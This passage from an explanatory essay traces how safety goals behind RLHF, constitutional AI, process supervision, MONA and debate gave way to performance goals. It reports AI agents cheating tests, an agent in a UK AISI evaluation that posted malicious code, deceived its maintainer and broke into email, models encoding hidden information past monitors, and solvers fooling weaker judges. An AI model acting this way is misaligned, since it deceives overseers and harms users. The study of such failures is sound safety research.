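More capable models may be able to exploit their graders in ways that are harder to notice than flattery. Replacing human graders with a program doesn't remove the problem, since Anthropic's models learned in 2025 to cheat on coding tasks graded by automatic tests.

In November 2026, Christiano gave a series of public lectures in Toronto that were much more pessimistic than his 2023 defence. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put the risk at about 50% if development continues as fast as possible.

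Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, described RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure". They argued that it gives models an incentive to get high scores, which is different from teaching them to help people. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano also said AI systems can tell when someone is testing them and are already adjusting their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. Good ratings would then show how a model behaves when it expects a grade, but may reveal little about how it behaves otherwise.

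Christiano's main example was an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent given a challenge posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code. It also broke into the maintainer's email. This is alarming, and it fits the idea of a system that puts completing a task ahead of what people wanted. But one incident can't show which part of the agent's training was responsible, and the agent was deceiving someone who stood in its way, not someone grading it.

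The warning is largely consistent with Christiano's views in 2023, when he already believed that RLHF had fundamental difficulties and that a model trained this way would probably try to produce whatever people rated highly, even if that harmed them. He has mainly changed his estimate of how soon this would become dangerous. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligent AI under control. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board, though he told Patel he was speaking as a private citizen. His forecast is an expert's judgement, not an experimental result, but he has little obvious reason to understate the value of a method he helped invent.

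### From human ratings to AI feedback

Human ratings are also slow to collect. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, giving 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt and at least about 198,000 in total. A developer that changes its definition of a good answer may have to collect new ratings.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human ratings of harmfulness with judgements by an AI system, but kept human ratings of helpfulness. The developers write a short list of principles, called the constitution. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles, and the developers train it on the improved versions. A model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and the developers use its choices to train the reward model.

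The paper gives four reasons for the method. Anthropic wanted to explore how AI could help supervise other AI, and to make the rules governing a model's behaviour easier to see. It also wanted a harmless assistant that explained its objections instead of evading questions, which would reduce the conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness. Finally, it wanted to change a model's objectives without collecting new human ratings each time. The first two reasons mainly concern safety, the third combines safety with usefulness, and the fourth would appeal to any developer.

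The fourth benefit doesn't depend on the content of the constitution. A developer can ask a model which of two answers is clearer, funnier or more likely to keep a customer, and use its choices in the same way. Developers can therefore easily adopt the cheap ratings without the principles about harm that originally came with them. A company that uses AI feedback isn't necessarily using it to make a model safer.

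OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update shows how a commercial system can keep written principles that have little effect. OpenAI trains its models on good answers written by people or by existing models, and one of its rewards reflects whether an answer follows the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Publishing the rules preserves one of the aims of *Constitutional AI*, because outsiders can read them. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but the updated model was sycophantic anyway. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and had just given users' approval more influence.

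AI feedback could restore the safeguard that InstructGPT weakened. AI judgements are cheap, so a developer can keep collecting new comparisons as a model learns, as the 2017 researchers recommended. But if the AI judge learned its standards from hurried people, it may accept the same misleading arguments that they do. A developer could test for this by giving the judge persuasive wrong answers, like those in Wen and colleagues' experiments, and comparing its verdicts with those of experts who have as much time as they need.

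## Process supervision: sold on accuracy, then displaced

Companies kept using RLHF because people continued to prefer the models it produced, but process supervision soon lost its commercial appeal. In 2023 OpenAI announced that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning was safer and produced more accurate answers than rewarding the final answer. Within two years, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading reasoning model mainly by rewarding final answers. A few months later, safety researchers warned that rewarding the steps could make a model's written reasoning a less faithful guide to its decisions.

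### Why a person should approve the steps

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that a company trains to make money using a computer. The agent discovers that it can do this by emailing people ransomware. Rewarding it for profit reinforces this behavior unless somebody notices and intervenes. The agent has much less incentive to learn the behavior if a person has to approve each step before it earns any reward.

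Safety researchers have proposed two versions of this idea, which Steven Byrnes compares in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought wanted to break tasks into steps that people can understand, and to supervise the reasoning in each one. Holden Karnofsky, who credits the idea mainly to Paul Christiano, described a version in which the AI thinks for a limited time without access to the outside world and then proposes an action. Its reasoning doesn't have to be readable. People sometimes judge the proposal before anyone carries it out, and their verdict changes only the thinking that led to it. The AI never earns a reward for what happens after it acts.

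Byrnes accepts that Karnofsky's version would stop developers from accidentally rewarding small grabs for power. But it would also train the AI to make its proposals look better than they are, and it wouldn't stop an AI that already had a harmful goal and was waiting for a chance to pursue it.

### Fewer reasoning errors, similar accuracy

DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) gave a 70-billion-parameter model the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. They measured how often its final answer was wrong. They also had people check how often a right answer rested on at least one wrong step, because an automatic check of the answer misses those errors.

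In each case below, the model wrote 96 solutions to a problem and a reward model helped choose one.

| How the model learned | Reward model used to choose | Wrong final answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right final answers | Outcome | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process | 14.1% | 3.5% |
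| Imitation, then training on an outcome reward model | Outcome | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then training on a process reward model | Process | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Process feedback made little difference to accuracy, but the model trained only on final answers produced flawed reasoning much more often. The figures for flawed reasoning are rough, since the 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to agree on an error and 22.8% if one rater's judgment was enough.

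Uesato and colleagues also found, surprisingly, that the outcome reward models' scores agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels used to train the models. They warned that this might be specific to GSM8K. In the last two rows, where the model itself was trained on a reward model's scores, step labels brought no advantage on either measure.

### OpenAI's 800,000 labels

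Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems, a stronger model and far more feedback than Uesato and colleagues. The problems came from MATH, a set of competition problems, and the models were fine-tuned from GPT-4. OpenAI's contractors supplied about 800,000 step labels, compared with Uesato's 10,000 or so, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

The contractors marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and in most of the work they stopped at the first negative one. OpenAI mainly showed them solutions that its current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. A smaller experiment suggested that choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

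The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution with ten steps, each with a probability of 0.95, scores 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If a solution instead has nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.2, the one weak step lowers its score to about 0.18. An outcome reward model is trained only on whether whole solutions were right, so it has to infer where the wrong ones failed.

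To test the reward models, the team had one fixed model write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, then checked the final answer of the solution each reward model scored highest. The process reward model's top-scored solution had the right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. The process reward model beat both the outcome reward model and majority voting, which takes the most common answer, and its lead grew with the number of solutions.

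The team also tried recent exams that the models couldn't have seen in training, with 100 solutions per question:

| Exam | Questions | Outcome reward model | Process reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10/12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

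The process reward model's overall lead of nine points over the outcome reward model slightly overstates its advantage. On all three AP exams, the outcome reward model did worse than majority voting, which needs no reward model. The process reward model led the better of the two alternatives on each exam by about four to eight points.

The two reward models had also learned from different solutions, so the team ran a fairer comparison with much smaller models. The team trained every small reward model on the same solutions and used the large process reward model in place of human labellers. The small models trained on step labels still performed clearly best. Those trained on the large model's labels for whole solutions came second, ahead of those trained on automatic checks of the final answer, because the large model could detect right answers reached by wrong reasoning.

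This is strong evidence that step labels produce a better judge of mathematical solutions, but weaker evidence about safety, because the accuracy scores count only final answers. Uesato and colleagues had measured the reasoning itself and found that it improved without much gain in accuracy, whereas OpenAI's headline results were a gain in accuracy.

### A negative tax, in mathematics

Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is inherently safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, instead of treating a good outcome as a sign of good behaviour. They also said it has a negative alignment tax, a claim that OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) qualified with "at least in the math domain". Both publications said the lack of a tax could lead more developers to adopt the method, which would be good for alignment.

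The claim of a negative tax holds only for performance. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the study, had counted payments to the people who give feedback as a development tax. Process supervision had a positive development tax because its step labels needed a large human workforce, whereas a computer can check final answers in MATH for almost nothing.

Process supervision would add little extra work on tasks without an easy check. People must judge the final result of those tasks anyway, and deciding whether a solution is correct takes about as much work as finding its first mistake. OpenAI had therefore shown its performance gain in a field where outcome supervision took unusually little work, and where a developer would later have the most reason to switch to outcome supervision.

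OpenAI's announcement also said that process supervision directly trains a model to reason in ways people endorse. The experiment didn't do this, because it used the step labels to train only the reward model and didn't use that model's scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. Lightman and colleagues said this explicitly and called such training a natural next step.

The difference matters for both safety and performance. Choosing among samples doesn't change the model that writes them. If one in a hundred of its solutions is deceptive, that rate stays the same however good the judge is, although the judge may discard the deceptive ones. Training the model to score well with the judge could make deceptive solutions rarer, but it also gives the model many chances to learn what the judge gets wrong.

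### Step labels without people

Researchers soon looked for cheaper labels. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common approach that scores each step without a human reader. A model completes a partly finished solution many times. If six of eight attempts reach the right answer, the latest step scores 0.75.

This still scores each step, as process supervision does, but drops the human approval that was its safety property. A step gets a high score because it tends to lead to a right answer, even if a person would object to it. That may do little harm in mathematics, but the agent in Farquhar and colleagues' example could score very well for sending ransomware, because ransomware often leads to a profit.

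Automatic labels also left some technical problems unsolved. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward, one of the most critical challenges for process reward models. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing process reward models typically fail on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH.

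### DeepSeek rewards the answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released with open weights in January 2025. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, from a pretrained model, rewarding only correct answers and correct formatting of the reasoning and answer. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

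For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and training compared each answer's reward, r, with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and each right answer gets a reward of 1, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A right answer reached by bad reasoning gets the same credit as one reached by sound reasoning.

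DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and listed three problems with them. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Their correctness is also hard to judge, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more compute and complicates training. DeepSeek gave no scores for these attempts and said its failures didn't prove the approach couldn't work.

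DeepSeek still found process reward models good at ranking finished answers, which is what OpenAI had tested. Its negative result concerns the next step, training, which OpenAI's study had left out, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's accuracy figures.

OpenAI had seen a safety benefit in process supervision because it keeps a model close to reasoning people approve of. DeepSeek, by contrast, suspected that human patterns of reasoning would keep its model from finding better ones.

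R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable reasoning. If readable reasoning is a safety property, DeepSeek accepted a small alignment tax for it.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that nobody had published as much detail about how OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.7 or Gemini 2.5 worked as was available for DeepSeek-R1. The evidence that outcome rewards displaced process rewards therefore comes largely from open models and from what companies say about their policies.

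Research on step rewards has continued. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, still considered rewards for final answers limited because they capture little about the steps in between. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that process reward models are unnecessary for tasks with checkable answers, but that outcome rewards alone may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing. Process supervision may still be commercially useful for subjective tasks, though OpenAI had shown its accuracy gain only on questions with checkable answers.

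### When the written steps aren't the process

Process supervision is safe only if the reasoning people approve is what produces the result. Byrnes objected that each written step is the outcome of hidden computation, so a person who rewards the step is still rewarding an outcome. A model could work out one plan internally and write down a different one.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) made this a practical concern in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose many co-authors included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They wanted developers to use automatic monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Models often wrote things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

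Korbak and colleagues think rewards for outcomes help explain this openness. Rewarding only the final answer puts little pressure on the model to make its reasoning look innocent, but if developers reward the reasoning too, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts and misbehave anyway. The paper cites work by Baker and colleagues (2025) on the danger that such training makes the reasoning less faithful. Bowen Baker, that work's lead author, had also co-written OpenAI's 2023 study.

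Despite this warning, Korbak and colleagues thought process supervision might make models reason more safely, and that a large improvement in alignment could justify a small loss of monitorability. They also listed ways outcome rewards could make reasoning harder to follow. For example, with enough training on outcome rewards, a model might drift away from ordinary English.

An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows how approved text can carry hidden information. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash judge invented loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then decided using only the rewritten text. They set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

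After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor almost never flagged a problem. The model had learned to signal nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with more doubt. Changing only the nationality in the test applications sharply reduced the model's performance.

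The experiment shows that a reader can approve every sentence and still miss the information that decides the outcome. It doesn't show that the monitor's penalty taught the model to hide anything. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model received more reward for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden signal. They think it was already inclined not to mention nationality.

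### What developers do now

OpenAI had hoped process supervision would spread, but it now has a policy against one of the most direct ways of using it, which is directly grading chains of thought while training reasoning models with reinforcement learning. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI says it adopted the policy after showing that such grading can produce misleading reasoning.

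OpenAI hasn't always followed the policy. In the same post, it disclosed that it had accidentally graded reasoning while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. The reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

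Anthropic made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These incidents show that a company can lose a safety property by accident.

DeepSeek graded R1's helpfulness only on its final summary, partly to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but deliberately graded harmlessness on the reasoning as well. That could discourage R1 from planning harm, or only from writing such plans down.

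Leaving the reasoning alone may not keep it informative for long. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring. Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that reinforcement learning can increase this control, and that better pretraining lets models do more without writing their reasoning down. It concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute had expected.

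Some researchers have therefore returned to rewarding the reasoning, but for a different quality. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward for reasoning that is informative about the model's output. In a made-up example, someone who sees only a request thinks there is a 50% chance the model will refuse it, then raises that to 90% after reading the model's reasoning. The reader's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, and the reward encourages such reductions.

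This reward doesn't depend on whether anyone approves of the reasoning, so reasoning that openly plans misbehavior can score as well as harmless reasoning. The reward improved monitorability in all three models that the team had deliberately made harder to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* doesn't establish whether the gains would persist after further training or in a model that tries to evade monitoring.

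### MONA keeps the property and accepts a cost

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed Karnofsky's version of process supervision into a training method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for its immediate result and for everything that follows. MONA instead chooses the action that maximises

immediate reward + approval

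where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them, and was rewarded for each step. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write valid but very easy tests, which made the second reward easy to earn. Under MONA, the reward for the program couldn't influence how the model wrote the tests, and it didn't learn to do this. In the loan experiment, a model trained with MONA made about the best decisions possible without using nationality.

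MONA and ordinary training received the same rewards for each step. Step rewards alone therefore didn't prevent cheating, because ordinary training still let later success reinforce the steps that had made cheating possible. The researchers also tried calculating approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and measuring how well it did, which is close to how researchers had automated step labels in mathematics. Hidden use of nationality returned, so automated labels of this kind would undermine MONA.

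Whether MONA improves performance depends on the measure. In the programming test, it earned less of the reward that the developers could observe, but its programs did better on thorough tests hidden from the model. A company that looked only at the training reward would have seen a positive alignment tax, even though its customers would have received better programs.

In other cases, process supervision may reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would probably never have found move 37, the move by DeepMind's AlphaGo that Go experts at first took for a mistake. An overseer can't approve a brilliant plan that looks foolish. Byrnes expects the loss of performance to be enormous for very capable AI, perhaps so large that the AI could do nothing significant, though he assumes such AI will work quite differently from today's language models.

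Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose risks they consider limited and would rather address with better monitoring. They present it as preparation for AI whose plans people can't evaluate. MONA also leaves some problems unsolved, including sycophancy, which can occur within a single answer. The experiments were small, and the tasks that used a language model had only two steps each, so nobody yet knows how much performance a commercial agent would lose by using MONA.

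### Accuracy was a reason to switch

OpenAI measured the negative alignment tax of process supervision against one alternative, an outcome reward model that chose among finished solutions. DeepSeek used a different method, reinforcement learning on answers that a computer could check. Once that method worked so well, a developer that wanted step labels only for their accuracy had no reason to keep paying for them. A safety argument for step labels might not have persuaded that developer either, but another method's higher scores would not have refuted it.

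Developers would at least have known what they were giving up if they had measured the safety property. Uesato and colleagues had already shown how to measure it, by counting correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. Developers could have compared later methods on this count and on whether a model's written steps reveal what it is about to do.

If step rewards had kept the accuracy lead that OpenAI claimed for them, companies might have spent years grading their models' reasoning before anyone checked whether this taught the models to conceal things. Accuracy scores would not have revealed the concealment.

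## Debate: from a check on stronger models to a way of raising scores

Machine-learning researchers use "debate" for two methods. In 2018, safety researchers proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other so that a weaker judge could find the truth. In 2023, another team had copies of a chatbot read each other's answers and revise their own, which raised their scores. The second method has no weaker judge, and its debaters gain nothing by exposing one another's mistakes.

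### Two debaters and a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, wanted to extend human feedback to questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two AI systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One system can win only if the other loses. Developers would train a model to win such debates against copies of itself. Afterwards, a user could ask it for an answer without holding a debate.

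The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Each then raises a point the judge would not have thought of. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

The judge also needs to check only a small part of a long argument. Suppose Alice states how many primes are in the range up to 2²⁰, about a million, and how many of them are in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After 20 divisions only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations could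 settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. Mathematicians believe this class is much larger than NP, the class of problems whose answers such a judge could check alone.

Real debaters aren't perfect, and lies may be hard to refute. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a problem that Barnes and Christiano found in 2020. A debater defending a wrong answer could make an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater had no short reply.

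### The experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six random pixels. The two debaters saw the whole picture. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing pixels to show the judge.

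| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar must name a digit first | Debate, liar can keep changing the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The judge did much better when the liar had to commit to one digit. The judge then had to choose between two digits instead of ten, but the researchers offset this advantage by counting the judge as wrong if any of the nine possible lies would have fooled it.

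Irving and colleagues hid most of each picture from the judge to imitate a person supervising a system that knows more. The judge's improved accuracy could be described as a capability gain, but a researcher who only wanted accuracy would have shown the judge the whole picture. The result is evidence that honest debaters have an advantage in this game, but not that training produces honest debaters, because a search program, not a trained model, chose the pixels.

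Irving and colleagues argued for a low alignment tax. They hoped that systems trained by debate would be about as strong as systems trained without safety measures, and warned that developers would be less likely to use debate if it made AI weaker. They also suggested that looking for objections to one's own view is a good way to think, but they didn't promise higher scores. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate*, called debate "an AI safety technique".

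### Copies that compare answers

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) made the name "debate" common in machine learning with *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They gave the same question to several copies of the model behind ChatGPT, usually three. Each copy answered, read the others' answers and updated its own, and the process repeated. The method required no further training, so anyone with access to a chatbot could use it.

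| Task | One copy | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Quality of chess moves (a chess program's score) | 91.4 | 102.2 | 122.9 |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0% | – | 73.8% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9% | – | 71.1% |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3% | – | 45.2% |

Debate sometimes reached the right answer even when every copy had started with a wrong one. But the evidence that debate beats voting is weaker than it looks. The researchers used only 100 GSM8K problems, and debate's four-point lead was about the size of the margin of error. Three copies that debate for two rounds also write at least twice as many answers as three copies that vote once.

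Du and colleagues also reported that the copies were rather "agreeable", perhaps because of RLHF. The copies usually settled on one answer, but sometimes that answer was wrong and their responses confidently described it as correct.

### How the two methods differ

| | Debate as proposed in 2018 | Multi-agent debate |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Debaters learn by playing against copies of themselves | None, only prompts |
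| Incentives | One debater wins and the other loses | Each copy tries to improve its own answer |
| Who decides | A weaker judge, ideally a person | The copies, by agreeing or voting |
| What experiments ask | Can a weaker judge find the truth with the debaters' help? | Do models answer more accurately after reading each other's answers? |

Some later methods don't fit this table neatly. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) divides multi-agent debate into collaborative and adversarial forms, so some versions meant to raise scores do have opposing sides. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models to take part in multi-agent debate. The clearest remaining difference is that the 2018 proposal relies on a judge less capable than the debaters.

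Du and colleagues' multi-agent debate lacks two safety properties: a debater with a reason to expose deception and a judge who can use what that debater reveals. If every copy has the same harmful goal, the method gives none of them a reason to report the others. The debaters in the 2018 design could also be copies of one model, but each would gain by exposing the other.

Du and colleagues claimed neither property; they claimed better reasoning and fewer false statements. Researchers who define alignment as task reliability could call that a safety gain, but Du and colleagues didn't present their method as a way to supervise stronger AI. They cited the 2018 proposal as similar work and noted that it relied on people to judge the debates.

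### Does multi-agent debate beat a vote?

Majority voting is a demanding baseline because it improves as a model gives more answers. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and makes its mistakes independently. A vote among three answers is right 78% of the time, and a vote among nine is right 90% of the time. If three copies each answer three times during a debate, the fair comparison is with the vote among nine. (Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so they gain less from voting.)

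Huang and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 and found that debate was no better than a majority vote among the same number of answers, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). *Debate or Vote* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation. In its mathematical model, the copies' average accuracy is a martingale, which means that another round of debate is not expected to change it. Debate changes right answers to wrong ones about as often as it changes wrong answers to right ones, so any gain comes from the final vote.

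In some experiments, debate lowered accuracy. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten groups made up of three small models on three sets of questions, comparing a vote on the first answers with a vote after debate. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 cases, including all ten on commonsense questions, although many of the differences were small. In the worst case, it fell from 40% to 28%. Models often changed right answers to match the others'.

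*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested a three-round debate among three small models against a single answer and against a vote among nine separate answers. Debate beat the single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three sets of questions. It had no clear advantage over the vote on any set, and lost to it by 2.3 points on commonsense questions. Debate also processed 3.4 times as much text as the vote, because the models had to keep rereading one another's answers. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found that debate among copies of small models did no better than having each copy correct its own work, and used two to three times as much computation.

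More elaborate versions of debate can do better. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) added estimates of the models' confidence and a memory of past problems, and on average it beat a vote among nine answers with each of the three models tested. The two methods called the model equally often, but debate may have used more computing if the debaters had more to read. On economics questions that most copies of the model had initially answered wrong, all three debate methods the paper tested got fewer than 10% right.

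On this evidence, the basic method does little better than voting, at least for small models. Du and colleagues had good reason to report a gain over a single answer, but most of that gain probably came from asking the model more than once.

### Does debate help a weaker judge?

Experiments on oversight usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for an answer and the judge can question the model. In the standard version, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

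*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) hid a science-fiction story from the judges and let the debaters quote from it. A program confirmed that the quotations were genuine.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. This supports the 2018 hope that competition makes persuasion help judges reach the right answer. However, the debaters' only advantage over the judges was that they could read the story, so the experiment doesn't show that debate helps a judge who has all the information but reasons less well.

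Kenton and colleagues tested debate in 2024 on nine sets of questions, including some on mathematics and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. It was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could read something the judge couldn't. The researchers thought consultancy was probably too easy to beat, because the consultant often had to argue for a wrong answer.

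In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used a fairer form of consultancy, in which the model defended its own answer. Their version of debate added a critic that agreed or disagreed with that answer. The critic made the judge clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones in three of five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting mistakes and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Longer exchanges helped no more than a single critique.

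People may benefit from debate more than models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics with 507 people, chosen so that about half began with a false belief. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy didn't help. The gain is encouraging, but guessing between the two options would have scored 50%. Among AI judges, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could have been chance.

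### Training with debate

The 2018 proposal intended models to be trained by debate, but none of these experiments did that. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. If it accepted a solution six of the eight times, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

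Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments made to look as if the judge had written them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and the solver maintained its accuracy.

Debate also raised the solver's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, while training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%. The researchers reported the gain from debate but considered the judge's reliability more important, and measured the two separately.

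The Google DeepMind team says that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the solver's accuracy also rose, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with false criticisms. Judged by accuracy alone, both experiments would have looked successful.

The Google DeepMind team had the same trouble until it limited the critic to 150 words. The team thinks critics will learn to fool the judge by default. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations despite the limit. Debate also took longer to train, and nobody knows whether these results would carry over to subjects without clear right answers.

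Some researchers now want to replace competition with cooperation. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) argues that competing debaters have little reason to give the judge useful information. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a cooperative method beat debate by 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges but did worse for stronger ones. A higher score isn't enough reason to prefer cooperation, because tests with models that aren't trying to deceive anyone can't measure the risk that debaters could agree on a lie. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea because of this risk.

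### Diverted attention or a shared name?

One could see multi-agent debate as a case of performance displacing safety. It has the name of a safety method but not the weaker judge, and researchers could use it to raise scores on familiar benchmarks quickly, without any training. A researcher interested in debate could publish on multi-agent debate much more easily than on oversight.

The history fits better with two separate lines of work. Du and colleagues took inspiration from Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* and didn't start by removing safeguards from the 2018 method. Oversight research also grew after their paper appeared. Most of the experiments with AI debaters described above date from 2024 or later, when models could argue well enough to make them worthwhile. Multi-agent debate might have reduced the number of these experiments, but showing this would take evidence that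 it drew people or money away from oversight research.

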